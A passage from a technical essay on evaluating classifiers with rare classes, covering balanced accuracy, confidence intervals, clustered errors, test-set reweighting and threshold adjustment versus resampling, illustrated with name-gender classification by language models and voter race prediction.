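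Balanced accuracy weights each item in inverse proportion to the size of its class. With 917 acceptable answers and 83 violations, one missed violation counts as much as about 11 false alarms, whereas accuracy counts the two errors equally. Neither ratio reflects how much harm the mistakes do, and adding acceptable answers to the golden set would change the ratio for balanced accuracy. It is better to estimate the harm from each kind of mistake and compare the judges' errors directly.

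With more than two classes, "balanced accuracy" has more than one meaning. Collot and colleagues, like most authors, use it for macro recall. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of metrics, uses it for the mean of macro recall and the macro true negative rate. The macro true negative rate is the share of items outside a class that the classifier correctly keeps out of it, averaged over the classes. For the invented table, macro recall is 67.7% and the macro true negative rate is 94.3%, so the survey's version gives 81.0%. Much of the difference comes from easy cases, such as recognising that a male name is not neutral. Random guessing would score 50% on the survey's version and 33.3% on macro recall.

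Collot and colleagues also state that macro recall and the average per-class J remain linearly related with more than two classes, which is true if the classes are equal in size but not in general. If the classifier in the invented table labelled one of its misclassified male names neutral instead of female, macro recall would stay the same. The average J would rise slightly, because one false alarm raises the false-alarm rate less among the 960 names that aren't neutral than among the 520 that aren't female.

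### GPT-3.5 and Mixtral

Macro recall makes a failure on a small class easier to notice than accuracy does, but it can still hide one. On the balanced American names of You and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral have nearly the same macro recall, 68.1% and 67.9%, but neutral recalls of 16.0% and 53.3%. These are the numbers of correct answers:

| True class | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
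| Male | 2,996 | 2,113 | −883 |
| Female | 3,162 | 2,806 | −356 |
| Neutral | 523 | 1,743 | +1,220 |
| Total | 6,681 | 6,662 | −19 |

Mixtral gets 1,220 more neutral names right and 1,239 fewer male and female ones, and the average shows only the difference of 19.

The two models suit different users. If the classes had the same shares as in the invented table and the recalls stayed the same, GPT-3.5 would label 91.0% of names correctly and Mixtral 74.3%, so GPT-3.5 is much better for a typical list. Mixtral would find over three times as many neutral names, but its neutral labels might be unreliable. In the worst case, where it labels every male and female name it gets wrong as neutral, only about 8% of its neutral labels on such a list would be correct. For GPT-3.5, the worst case is about 10%.

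The geometric mean clearly separates the two models, at 52.1% for GPT-3.5 and 66.6% for Mixtral, but it still doesn't show which classes the errors are in. Claude 3 Haiku scores 63.6%, only three points below Mixtral, although it recognises 30.0% of the neutral names. Haiku's weakness is almost entirely with neutral names, whereas Mixtral's is partly with male names.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, gives a similar example with three classes and 100 items. Micro F1 is 80.0%, macro recall is 74.4%, and the classifier recognises only half the items in one class. According to the guide, readers still need the results for each class to locate the errors.

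Macro recall can hide a failed class more easily when there are more classes. If a classifier never recognises one class out of three, its macro recall is at most 66.7%, but with 20 classes it can still reach 95%. Opitz suggests reporting the variance of the per-class scores when there are too many classes to list. A high variance would show that the classifier does much worse on some classes than on others, but not which ones, so it helps to also name the class with the lowest recall.

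## Building a test set with enough rare cases

The 15% recall for neutral names in the invented table is based on only 40 names. Recognising three more would have raised recall to 22.5%, and a difference of that size could easily happen by chance in so small a group. The evaluator needs more neutral names, because changing the metric doesn't fix this. How they collect those names determines which scores they can still take directly from the table.

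### Natural, equal and enriched samples

A natural sample is a random draw from the data the classifier will be used on. Its class shares match the population's, apart from chance variation, so every metric in the earlier sections needs no adjustment. But it contains few rare cases.

An equal sample has the same number of items from each class. Per-class recall and macro recall are still valid. Accuracy equals macro recall and no longer estimates how often the classifier will be right in use. Precision, F1, kappa and the Matthews coefficient apply to a population in which a third of the names are neutral.

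An enriched sample is a natural sample with extra rare cases added. An evaluator might draw 833 names at random, of which about 33 would be neutral, and add 167 more neutral names. Recall and macro recall are valid here too. All the other metrics need reweighting.

The table compares the three designs for 1,000 names, using the invented classifier's recalls. The last three columns give standard errors in percentage points. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Accuracy here means population accuracy, reweighted where necessary.

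| Sample | Male, female, neutral names | Accuracy | Neutral recall | Macro recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural | 480, 480, 40 | 0.77 | 5.65 | 1.95 |
| Enriched | 400, 400, 200 | 0.81 | 2.52 | 1.01 |
| Equal | 333, 333, 334 | 0.88 | 1.95 | 0.89 |

(The 0.77 is a little below the 0.9 points given earlier for random samples, because these figures treat the class sizes as fixed and the population shares as known.)

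Enrichment more than halves the uncertainty about neutral recall and adds almost none to the estimate of overall accuracy. The equal sample reduces the uncertainty about neutral recall a little further, but makes the accuracy estimate slightly less precise. For most purposes the enriched sample is best, as long as the evaluator knows each class's share of the population.

Finding the extra rare cases is hard. A birth register already contains the counts of girls and boys, so anyone can pick out the neutral names before testing, but most tasks have no such register. Collot and colleagues consider a balanced set ideal for testing judges, but point out that nobody knows the true labels while building it. In their example, 8.3% of answers break a rule. At that rate, finding 400 violations means labelling about 4,800 answers. They add that discarding common cases to balance the classes wastes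 expensive labels, and that adding rare ones shifts the data away from what occurs naturally.

The extra cases should be a random draw from the whole class, or as close to one as possible, because weights can correct the shift in class shares but not bias in how the cases were found. If an evaluator looked for extra neutral names among those the classifier had labelled neutral, the classifier would get every one of them right. A website's list of popular unisex names would be less biased, but it would still favour well-known examples, which are probably easier to classify.

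Labelling errors also distort a rare class more. If annotators mislabel 1% of the 960 male and female names as neutral, those roughly ten names make up about a fifth of the neutral row.

### Weighting back to the population

To recover population figures from an equal or enriched sample, multiply every count in a class's row by

weight = population share of the class / its share of the test set

and then calculate the metrics as usual. Section 3 multiplied the neutral row of the invented table by 12, which gave 480 names in each class. Unweighted, accuracy in that version is (450 + 453 + 72) / 1,440 = 67.7%, the same as macro recall. If the population shares are 48%, 48% and 4%, the weights are 0.48 / 0.333 = 1.44 for male and female names and 0.04 / 0.333 = 0.12 for neutral ones. This gives

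accuracy = (1.44 × 450 + 1.44 × 453 + 0.12 × 72) / 1,440 = 90.9%

neutral precision = (0.12 × 72) / (0.12 × 72 + 1.44 × 4) = 60.0%

Both match the original table.

Weighting can also give every class the same total weight when a test set has unequal class sizes, a step Opitz calls prevalence calibration. He proves that accuracy then equals macro recall and weighted F1 equals macro F1. He also suggests this calibration for macro precision and macro F1.

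With two classes, the effect of the mix on accuracy is simple enough to read off a formula. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* writes the accuracy of a diagnostic test as

accuracy = specificity + (sensitivity − specificity) × prevalence

where sensitivity is recall for the ill and specificity is recall for the healthy. Accuracy therefore rises with the share of ill people if the test recognises them better than healthy ones, and falls if it recognises them worse. For "neutral" against all other names, the invented classifier has a sensitivity of 15% and a specificity of 99.6%. Its one-versus-rest accuracy is 96.2% when 4% of names are neutral and 71.4% when a third are. Someone who moved from a natural to an equal sample could easily mistake this for a collapse in quality.

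Reweighted precision needs more caution than reweighted accuracy. In the equal version of the table, neutral precision depends on four false alarms, each counting 12 times as much as a neutral name. One more false alarm would lower precision from 60% to 55%, and one fewer would raise it to 67%. Adding more neutral names doesn't reduce this sensitivity, because the false alarms come from the male and female rows. An evaluator who cares about precision should instead check a random sample of the names that the classifier labels neutral, much as Amendola and colleagues did when they chose Stack Overflow user names based on the program's own answers.

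A single weight per class can be too simple, as in the American data of You and colleagues. They sampled equally from each year as well as each label, so the test set has about 30 neutral names from every year from 1914 to 2022. Neutral names became much more common after 2000, but about 79% of the neutral items in the test set are from 1999 or earlier. GPT-3.5's neutral recall of 16.0% therefore mostly reflects its performance on older neutral names.

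Estimating recall for all the neutral names in the register requires weighting each year's recall by the number of neutral names in that year. The paper gives neither those numbers nor the recall by year. It also doesn't give the natural share of neutral names, so readers have to find that elsewhere to estimate population accuracy.

### When recall carries over

This reweighting assumes that each class's recall stays the same when the class shares change. That is guaranteed only if the mix of items within each class also stays the same. Drawing more neutral names at random from the same register meets this condition, but moving to another register may not.

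Recall for a class can differ between test sets even when the class shares are the same. In the three balanced test sets of You and colleagues, neutral names make up a third of each set and the prompt is the same, yet GPT-3.5 recognised 16.0% of the neutral names in the American set, 27.7% in the Canadian set (62 of 224) and 8.9% in the French set (41 of 460). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the Canadian and French results. Applying the Canadian recall to French names would overestimate it by a factor of three.

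A comparison within the American data is questionable as further evidence because its figures conflict with the paper's description of the test sets. GPT-3.5's neutral recall was 16.0% on the balanced test set and 31.8% on the names whose label had changed over time, which the paper says were taken from the balanced set. These recalls mean 523 correct answers on all 3,270 neutral items in the balanced set, but 738 on the 2,321 neutral items with changing labels. Even if those items were easier for this model, a subset can't contain more correct answers than the full set.

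Llama 2's results conflict in the opposite direction, because it missed 134 neutral items in the smaller set and only 11 in the larger one. Either the smaller set includes names from elsewhere, or the models ran with a different prompt or different settings. The doubled recall is still a good reason not to apply a figure from one test to another, but it is weaker evidence about the names themselves. The same doubt applies to the Canadian names with changing labels in Section 3, where the names did differ but the conditions may have too.

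Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect. A test usually detects advanced disease more easily than early disease. A specialist clinic sees a higher share of ill patients than a family doctor does, and those patients tend to be more seriously ill, so the test's recall can rise with the share of ill patients. For names, the equivalent of severity is how evenly a name is split between girls and boys. A name given to girls half the time and one given to girls 80% of the time are both neutral by You and colleagues' rule, but a model is far more likely to call the second female. If two countries have different proportions of such borderline names, the same model's recall on neutral names will differ between them.

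The remedy is to divide the class into groups that may differ in difficulty, such as by decade, country or evenness of the split, and compare recall between them. If recall differs, each group needs its own weight. GPT-3.5's expected recall on a list whose neutral names are half French and half Canadian would be about 18%, the mean of 8.9% and 27.7%.

### An interval for 6 out of 40

The best-known 95% interval for a proportion is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 6 correct out of 40, it runs from 3.9% to 26.1%. This interval assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small classes. If the classifier had recognised none of the 40 names, the standard error would be zero and the interval would contain only 0%.

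Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions, for which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer. Intervals from the bootstrap, which redraws items from the test set many times and recalculates the score, also contained the true value less than 95% of the time. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. In the extreme case where none of the 40 answers is correct, every redrawn sample also has a recall of zero, so the interval has zero width.

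Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which has the following limits for a proportion p among n items:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. The formula pulls the centre of the interval towards 50%, more strongly when n is small, and the limits never fall below 0% or above 100%. For the neutral names, p = 0.15 and n = 40, so the interval runs from 7% to 29%. The invented classifier might therefore recognise one neutral name in 14 or more than one in four. If it had recognised none of the 40, the interval would run from 0% to 8.8%. The Wilson interval is built into SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing.

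For recall, n is the number of items in the class, however large the test set is. Bowyer and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks made up of many small subtasks, where the total number of questions is a poor guide to the uncertainty of any one result. For precision, n is the number of items that received the label. The invented classifier used the neutral label 10 times and was right 6 times, which gives an interval from 31% to 83% for its precision. Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would omit this result.

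Published recalls can be based on counts almost as small. GPT-3.5's male recall of 78.43% on French names with changing labels is 40 out of 51, assuming the appendix of You and colleagues swapped the male and female counts, as Section 2 concluded. The percentages confirm the swap. The appendix gives the male count as 59, but no whole number out of 59 gives 78.43%, while the female recall of 98.31% is 58 out of 59. The recalls of the other four models also fit only if the counts are swapped.

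With 40 correct out of 51, the interval for male recall runs from 65% to 88%. Claude 3 Haiku also got 40 right, Llama 3 got 38 and Mixtral got 42. These results, from 74.5% to 82.4%, all lie well inside the interval, so a ranking of the four models would depend on a handful of names. You et al. report recalls to two decimal places without intervals, which is common practice. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

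### Macro recall and the number of rare cases

Macro recall inherits the uncertainty of its weakest part. If the items are independent, the variances of the recalls add up, and dividing the sum of the recalls by the number of classes K divides its variance by K²:

variance of macro recall = (1/K²) × the sum over classes of recall × (1 − recall) / class size

The invented table gives these terms:

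| Class | Recall × (1 − recall) / class size | Share of the variance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Male | 0.0586 / 480 = 0.00012 | 3.6% |
| Female | 0.0531 / 480 = 0.00011 | 3.2% |
| Neutral | 0.1275 / 40 = 0.00319 | 93.2% |

The 40 neutral names make up 4% of the test set but account for about 93% of the variance. The standard error of macro recall is the square root of the summed variances, divided by 3, or 1.95 points, so the 95% interval around 67.7% runs from about 63.9% to 71.5%. Adding 40 neutral names would reduce the standard error to 1.42 points, while adding an unlimited number of male and female names would reduce it only to 1.88. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that balanced accuracy has this weakness, with the whole score becoming volatile when a rare class has few or unreliable labels.

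For a test set of fixed size, macro recall is most precise when each class's size is proportional to the square root of its recall × (1 − recall). For this classifier, that is about 29% male, 28% female and 43% neutral names. Compared with equal classes, this lowers the uncertainty in macro recall only from 0.89 to 0.87 points, and the recalls aren't known in advance, so equal classes are a sensible choice if macro recall is the main result.

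To plan for a given margin of error on the recall of one class, use

number of rare cases = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) / margin²

The recall is still a guess at this stage. Guessing 50% is safe because it gives the largest required number of neutral names. The last column shows how many names a natural sample would need to contain that many neutral ones, if 4% of names are neutral.

| Margin | Neutral names if recall is about 15% | Neutral names at worst | Size of natural sample at worst |
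|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ±10 points | 49 | 97 | 2,425 |
| ±5 points | 196 | 385 | 9,625 |
| ±3 points | 545 | 1,068 | 26,700 |

Halving the margin of error on recall takes four times as many rare cases. A few hundred are usually a realistic target, which is enough to tell a recall of 15% from one of 30%, but not enough to tell whether one system is two points better than another.

Sometimes the aim is to show that a system beats a fixed standard. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, give a formula for this:

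number of items = (1.645 + 1.282)² × V / (expected score − standard)²

The two constants correspond to a one-sided test at the 5% level and a 90% chance of success, and V is the variance per item. For the recall of one class with independent items, V is recall × (1 − recall). To show that a new classifier recognises more than 15% of neutral names when its true recall is 25%, an evaluator needs 161 neutral names, about four times as many as in the invented test set.

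### When the same name appears more than once

Every calculation so far treats the items as independent. In the data of You and colleagues they aren't, because the same name can appear in several years. If a model sees only the name and always gives the same answer for a given name, it gets five neutral entries for Jamie all correct or all wrong, so together they provide only one piece of evidence about the model. Statisticians call such a group a cluster.

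If the 40 neutral names in the invented table were really 20 names that each appear twice, the classifier would have recognised 3 of 20 names. Recall would still be 15%, but the Wilson interval would widen from 7–29% to 5–36%. The interval for the French male recall may also be too narrow, since the paper doesn't state how many of the 51 items are different names.

Bowyer and colleagues describe the usual correction:

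clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × the sum over all pairs in the same cluster of (yᵢ − mean) × (yⱼ − mean)

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each pair counts twice, once in each order. If two entries in a cluster are both right or both wrong, their term in the sum is positive and the variance grows. For 20 names that appear twice, the added sum equals the ordinary variance, so the total doubles, as it should when half the items are copies.

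The sum can also be negative. Victory, for example, has a different label in each of three years. If all three entries are in the test set, a model that gives them all the same one of those labels gets exactly one right. Repeating a name across labels therefore makes overall accuracy more stable than it would be with independent items, while repeating it within a label makes recall less stable. Repetition across labels also breaks the assumption, in the variance formula for macro recall, that errors in different classes are independent. Each cluster therefore has to include all of a name's entries, across all its labels.

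Hong and colleagues extend the correction to any metric that is a smooth function of the confusion matrix, including macro F1 and the Matthews coefficient. For each cluster, they count the entries in every cell of the matrix and subtract the number expected for a cluster of that size. They estimate each cell's uncertainty from how much these differences vary between clusters. They then use the delta method, a standard technique, to convert this into uncertainty in the metric, multiplying by the rate at which the metric changes when that cell changes. They don't need to specify how the items within a cluster are related.

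The delta method is useful even without clusters, because F1 has no Wilson interval. For the invented table, assuming independent names and fixed class sizes, it gives the macro F1 of 69.7% a standard error of 2.8 points, or an interval from about 64% to 75%. The neutral row accounts for 95% of the variance, a slightly larger share than for macro recall.

Hong and colleagues tested their intervals in simulations with three classes. Each simulated test set had 50, 100 or 200 clusters of 100 to 300 items, and they repeated each setting 2,000 times. Items in a cluster were strongly related, either all to the same degree or less and less with distance, as in a series of measurements over time. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true macro F1 of 75.6% when the class shares were 47%, 26% and 27%:

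| Relation within clusters | Clusters | Allowing for clusters | Assuming independence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same for all pairs | 50 | 91.2% | 36.1% |
| Same for all pairs | 100 | 93.1% | 39.2% |
| Same for all pairs | 200 | 93.7% | 37.7% |
| Fading with distance | 50 | 94.7% | 92.2% |
| Fading with distance | 100 | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| Fading with distance | 200 | 94.7% | 91.4% |

When all items in a cluster were equally related, intervals that assumed independence missed the true value more than 60% of the time. With 50 clusters, the ordinary standard error was 0.5 points, but the true one was 1.8. Adding clusters didn't fix this, because both errors shrink together. A name repeated across years is closer to this case than to one where the correlation fades, since a model that isn't given the year has no basis for treating 1950 and 2010 differently.

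These simulations are less reassuring about rare classes because their smallest class made up 26% of the items, far above the 4% for the neutral names. In a separate two-class simulation, Hong and colleagues set one class's share at 1% and the recall of both classes at 70%. Under the strongest dependence, even the intervals that allowed for clusters contained the true F1 only 46.9% of the time with 25 clusters and 81.7% with 200. The larger test sets had about 40,000 items, about 400 of them rare. Four hundred rare cases are therefore not enough if they come from a few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the clustered correction is inadequate on small test sets.

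Correcting for clustering can change the conclusion, as an example with real data shows. Hong and colleagues trained a small model to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from smartphone sensors, and tested it on 25 people with several hundred measurements each. They asked whether its macro F1 of 0.774 exceeded a benchmark of 0.755, which they chose for illustration. The evidence is strong if every measurement counts as independent (standard error 0.004, p < 0.001), but weak if each person is treated as a cluster (standard error 0.020, p = 0.181). The fivefold difference in standard error doesn't depend on the benchmark, and it means that roughly 9,000 measurements gave only as much precision as a few hundred independent ones.

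The same applies to text. The Tumblr posts by men in Jaiswal and colleagues' data come from just 230 bloggers, so an interval based on the number of posts would be far too narrow. For names, the sample sizes in the planning table should count different names, and an evaluator who can add either a new neutral name or another year of an old one should add the new name. If the prompt includes the year of birth, a model may also make related errors on all names from the same year, so that each item belongs to two overlapping clusters, its name and its year. Hong and colleagues' method doesn't cover that case, but they point to existing techniques for overlapping clusters.

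## Balancing the training data and the decision rule

To raise recall on the neutral class, a developer has to change either the training or the way the classifier turns probabilities into labels. A larger test set only makes the estimate of that recall more precise.

Most classifiers estimate a probability for each class and return the most probable one. If the probabilities are right, no other rule gives higher expected accuracy. For example, if a name has a 50% probability of being male, 30% of being female and 20% of being neutral, "male" is more likely to be right than either other answer.

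A class with a 4% share seldom comes out on top. Without any evidence from the name itself, "male" is 12 times as probable as "neutral", and so is "female". Evidence multiplies that ratio, by Bayes' rule:

P(neutral) / P(male) = (0.04 / 0.48) × (frequency of the evidence among neutral names / frequency among male names)

A spelling or an ending therefore has to be more than 12 times as common among neutral names as among either male or female names for "neutral" to be the most probable answer. Of 100 names with the probabilities in the example, about 20 are neutral, but the classifier labels all 100 male. Its neutral recall on these names is zero even though its probabilities are correct.

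### Undercounted voters

*Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in voter records. TargetSmart, a company that sells voter data, estimates the probability that an American voter belongs to each of five racial or ethnic groups, and usually labels the voter with the most probable one. The researchers compared these labels with the race that 6.4 million North Carolina voters reported when they registered.

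The labels counted 28.2% fewer Black voters than the registrations, a shortfall of over 400,000 people. (The paper's abstract calls this percentage points, but Black voters make up only 22.7% of the sample, so it must be a relative figure.) Part of the error comes from the probabilities and part from choosing the most probable group. The table gives both parts as a percentage of each group's self-reported number:

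| Group | Error in the summed probabilities | Error added by choosing one label | Error in the labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | −16.3 | −11.9 | −28.2 |
| Asian | +10.8 | −30.9 | −20.1 |
| Native American | +64.4 | −96.7 | −32.8 |

(The last row is off by half a point in the paper.) The probabilities imply far too many Native American voters, but the labels include about a third too few. Smaller groups lose more voters when each person gets a single label.

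Dong and colleagues prove that a model can predict a class more often than it occurs even when the model is calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For any class, this excess is at most the average probability that the model gives to wrong answers. A better model therefore has a lower limit, but only a perfect model is certain to have no such bias.

Anyone who needs only a count can add up the probabilities without assigning labels. For the 100 names above, this gives 20 neutral names. If every person needs a label, Dong and colleagues suggest choosing all the labels together, so that the number in each group matches the sum of its probabilities. In North Carolina, this cut the total error in the group shares from 15.0 to 7.4 points and lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.1%. The method can't correct the probabilities, so it still undercounted Black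 voters by 16.3%.

The shares became much less accurate when the researchers took the common precaution of accepting only labels with a probability of at least 80%. This left 32.1% of voters unlabelled and raised the total error to 35.2 points.

Dong and colleagues expect similar problems for non-binary gender because the group is small and names may predict it poorly. They think that high-stakes studies of such groups will need self-reported data.

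### Dividing by the class share

If the aim is high macro recall, the most probable class is the wrong choice. With K classes and N items, a class contains N × share items, so each correct label in it adds 1 / (K × N × share) to macro recall. An item belongs to the class with probability p, so giving it that label adds on average

p / (K × N × share)

K and N are the same for every label. The best label is therefore the one with the highest probability divided by class share. For the example name:

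| Label | Probability | Class share | Probability / share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Male | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.04 |
| Female | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Neutral | 0.20 | 0.04 | 5.00 |

The answer changes from male to neutral, although it is now wrong 80% of the time. With these shares, any name with a neutral probability above 7.7% gets the neutral label, and no name below 4% does.

With two classes, the rule is to predict the rare class whenever its predicted probability exceeds its share of the data. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) shows that this threshold minimises the total weighted error when a missed rare case counts more than a false alarm by the ratio of the larger class's size to the smaller's.

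To see what the new rule costs, suppose that 80 of the 495 names labelled male in the invented table have the example's probabilities. If those are calibrated, 40 of the names are male, 24 female and 16 neutral. Suppose also that the rule changes no other labels. All 80 names then move to the neutral column:

| True class | Predicted male | Predicted female | Predicted neutral | Recall before | Recall after |
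|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Male | 410 | 28 | 42 | 93.8% | 85.4% |
| Female | 1 | 453 | 26 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Neutral | 4 | 14 | 22 | 15.0% | 55.0% |

Macro recall rises from 67.7% to 78.3%, and macro F1 from 69.7% to 72.8%. Accuracy falls from 90.9% to 88.5%, because the classifier labels 16 more neutral names correctly but 40 fewer male names. The 24 female names were misclassified before and still are. Neutral precision drops from 60.0% to 24.4%.

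The classifier now uses the neutral label 90 times for 40 neutral names, so it overcounts them instead of undercounting them.

Like macro recall, this rule gives a neutral name 12 times the weight of a male one. Users who value a correct neutral label differently can instead multiply the neutral probability by their own weight and leave the other two probabilities unchanged. The example name switches to neutral once that weight exceeds 2.5.

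### Changing the training data

The other remedies act before or during training. Suppose a training set holds 4,800 male, 4,800 female and 400 neutral names.

Oversampling repeats the neutral names until each appears 12 times. This adds no new information, and a model may memorise the repeated names.

Undersampling keeps all 400 neutral names and a random 400 from each of the other classes. This makes training faster but discards 8,800 of the 10,000 names.

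Synthetic examples are new items that resemble the rare ones. The best-known method is SMOTE, from 2002. It picks a rare item, then one of its five nearest neighbours in the same class, and places a new point at a random position on the line between them:

new item = item + λ × (neighbour − item), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

If the two items have the features (2, 4) and (4, 8) and λ is 0.25, the new item is (2.5, 5). Making the classes equal in size would require 11 such items for each neutral name. A developer first has to convert the names to numbers, and a point halfway between Jordan and Leslie may not correspond to any name.

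Class weighting leaves the data unchanged but counts each mistake on a neutral name 12 times as much during training. For many models, this has nearly the same effect as repeating each neutral name 12 times.

All four methods change the probabilities that the model learns. After training on equal classes, an ideal model's probabilities are those for a population in which a third of the names are neutral:

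new probability is proportional to old probability × (new training share / old training share)

For the example name, the probabilities become 15.6% male, 9.4% female and 75.0% neutral. The most probable label is now "neutral", but its predicted probability is 75% when the label is correct only 20% of the time. Changing only the decision rule, by dividing each probability by the class share, gives the same label and keeps the correct probability.

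A developer should not both balance the training data and divide the predicted probabilities by the original class shares, because this corrects for the imbalance twice. If a name has a 99% chance of being male and a 1% chance of being neutral, balanced training raises the neutral probability to about 11%. Dividing each class's probability by its original share then gives the name the neutral label.

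### Tests of rebalancing

Real models don't learn exact probabilities, so rebalancing could still help them tell the classes apart. Two studies from 2022 cast doubt on this. In one, van den Goorbergh and colleagues trained logistic regression models, a simple and common type, to predict medical risks. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) reports that oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE made these models strongly overestimate the risk of the rare outcome and did not improve their ability to rank patients. Moving the threshold would have brought the same gain in recall.

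Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, tested SMOTE, three related methods and plain oversampling with seven types of classifier on 73 two-class data sets. They measured ranking by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Balancing improved the weaker classifiers, such as single decision trees, but not XGBoost or CatBoost, two strong methods that combine many trees. It also improved LightGBM, which they also describe as state of the art, so the difference between strong and weak classifiers is less clear than their summary suggests.

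Elor and Averbuch-Elor's results for F1 explain why earlier studies had favoured balancing. With the usual threshold of 50%, balancing raised F1 for all seven classifiers. When they tuned the threshold on separate validation data, balancing helped only two of the weaker classifiers, and one of those could not use a tuned threshold because it returned labels without probabilities.

Andersen and colleagues added evidence from ten real medical data sets with 605,842 patients, in which the rarer outcome's share ranged from 1.9% to 34.9%. They balanced only the training data. The median change in ROC-AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.029 to 0.080, which is a worse result.

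One of their data sets has the same share as the neutral names: 4.0% of 45,431 people had undiagnosed diabetes. These are the results for XGBoost:

| Training data | ROC-AUC | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.027 |
| Oversampled | 0.83 | 0.162 |
| Undersampled | 0.83 | 0.184 |
| SMOTE | 0.82 | 0.043 |

Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.038. All three balanced models scored worse, although they ranked people about as well as the original model. This damage is close to what the formula for the changed probabilities predicts. Balancing a 4% class should multiply the odds of every prediction by 24, a shift of 3.18 in log-odds. The measured shift with oversampling was about 3.07.

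In the study's one exception, undersampling raised a random forest's ROC-AUC for low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91, but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, show how much the verdict depends on the metric. They compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 data sets and six types of classifier, which makes 636 comparisons:

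| Metric | Comparisons in which SMOTE was better |
|---|---:|
| Geometric mean of the recalls | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | 49.7% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 34.3% |

The first two metrics depend on the threshold, while the last two depend only on the ranking. SMOTE therefore mainly shifted the balance between the recalls, as a different threshold would. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold beat SMOTE by about 0.04 even on the geometric mean of the recalls. SMOTE also worsened the Brier score in 470 of the 636 comparisons. Of the 71 earlier studies the survey examined, only one compared its method with class weights, and only three compared theirs with a moved threshold.

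McDowell and colleagues tested the remedies on TabPFN-2.5, a model that takes labelled examples as input and classifies new items without any further training. Class weights are impossible here because there is no training step to apply them to. The researchers used 11 two-class data sets, gave the model 100, 500 or 1,000 examples, and set the rare class's share between 5% and 30%. These are the averages:

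| Remedy | Balanced accuracy | Recall for the worse class |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 71.0% | 44.6% |
| Threshold equal to the class share | 79.3% | 72.9% |
| Undersampling | 77.9% | 73.7% |
| Synthetic examples | 69.1% | 40.7% |
| Oversampling | 62.1% | 25.9% |

Undersampling did well even though the smallest setting left only ten examples. Oversampling did worse than no resampling, which the researchers attribute to overfitting the repeated examples. So oversampling and moving the decision threshold are not always equivalent.

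The paper also reports that TabPFN's probabilities are biased towards the majority class when the examples it learns from are imbalanced. That conclusion is doubtful, because the test sets were balanced. A perfectly calibrated model that learned from data in which one class made up 10% of the examples would look biased on a test set in which that class made up 50%.

Liu and Luo (2026) make the best case for rebalancing in *Tabular Imbalanced Learning*. They compared more than 40 methods on 57 data sets, 23 of them with more than two classes, and resampled only the training data. On the two-class tasks, class weights raised XGBoost's macro F1 from 60.9% to 69.9%, and the best method, which combines many models trained on undersampled data, reached 73.9%. On tasks with more than two classes, XGBoost scored 74.6% on its own and 75.8% with either SMOTE or class weights.

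The gain of nine points or more on two-class tasks is large, but Liu and Luo did not test a tuned threshold. F1 depends on the threshold, so their results don't contradict Elor and Averbuch-Elor. The 1.2-point gain on the other tasks is smaller than the variation of about 1.5 points between repeated runs. The resampling methods averaged 70.5% on those tasks, four points below plain XGBoost, so a developer who picked one at random would probably have made the model worse.

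On this evidence, it is best to start with a strong model, the original training data and an adjusted decision rule. Rebalancing is worth trying if the model is weak or returns no probabilities. Nearly all of the evidence concerns two classes, though, and McDowell and colleagues leave problems with more classes to future work. Dividing by the class share works for three labels in theory, but if the neutral probabilities are poor, it will mostly produce false alarms. In that case the developer needs to collect more real neutral names, because resampling can't supply them.

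### Faces with a non-binary class

Wu and colleagues collected real cases. They first trained a classifier on Adience, a collection of about 18,000 photographs labelled male or female, and it scored 94.37% accuracy on Adience's test images. They then tested it on 1,260 images from two collections they had assembled, 510 from one of non-binary people and the rest from a more racially diverse one. Accuracy fell to 51.67%, and recall was zero for the non-binary class, which was missing from Adience's labels.

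The researchers added the non-binary label and retrained on 2,519 images, including 1,019 of non-binary people. The best version, which combines three models, reached 90.39% overall accuracy, with recalls of 90.02% for men, 88.65% for women and 91.97% for non-binary people.

Wu and colleagues credit oversampling, among other techniques, for their new system's improvement, but they oversampled the male class, from 753 images to 1,019. Non-binary people were already the largest class in the training data, at 40%. The new system classified 488 more test images correctly than the old one, and 469 of those show non-binary people. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from adding a non-binary label and images for it, and the study provides no evidence on how to treat a rare class.

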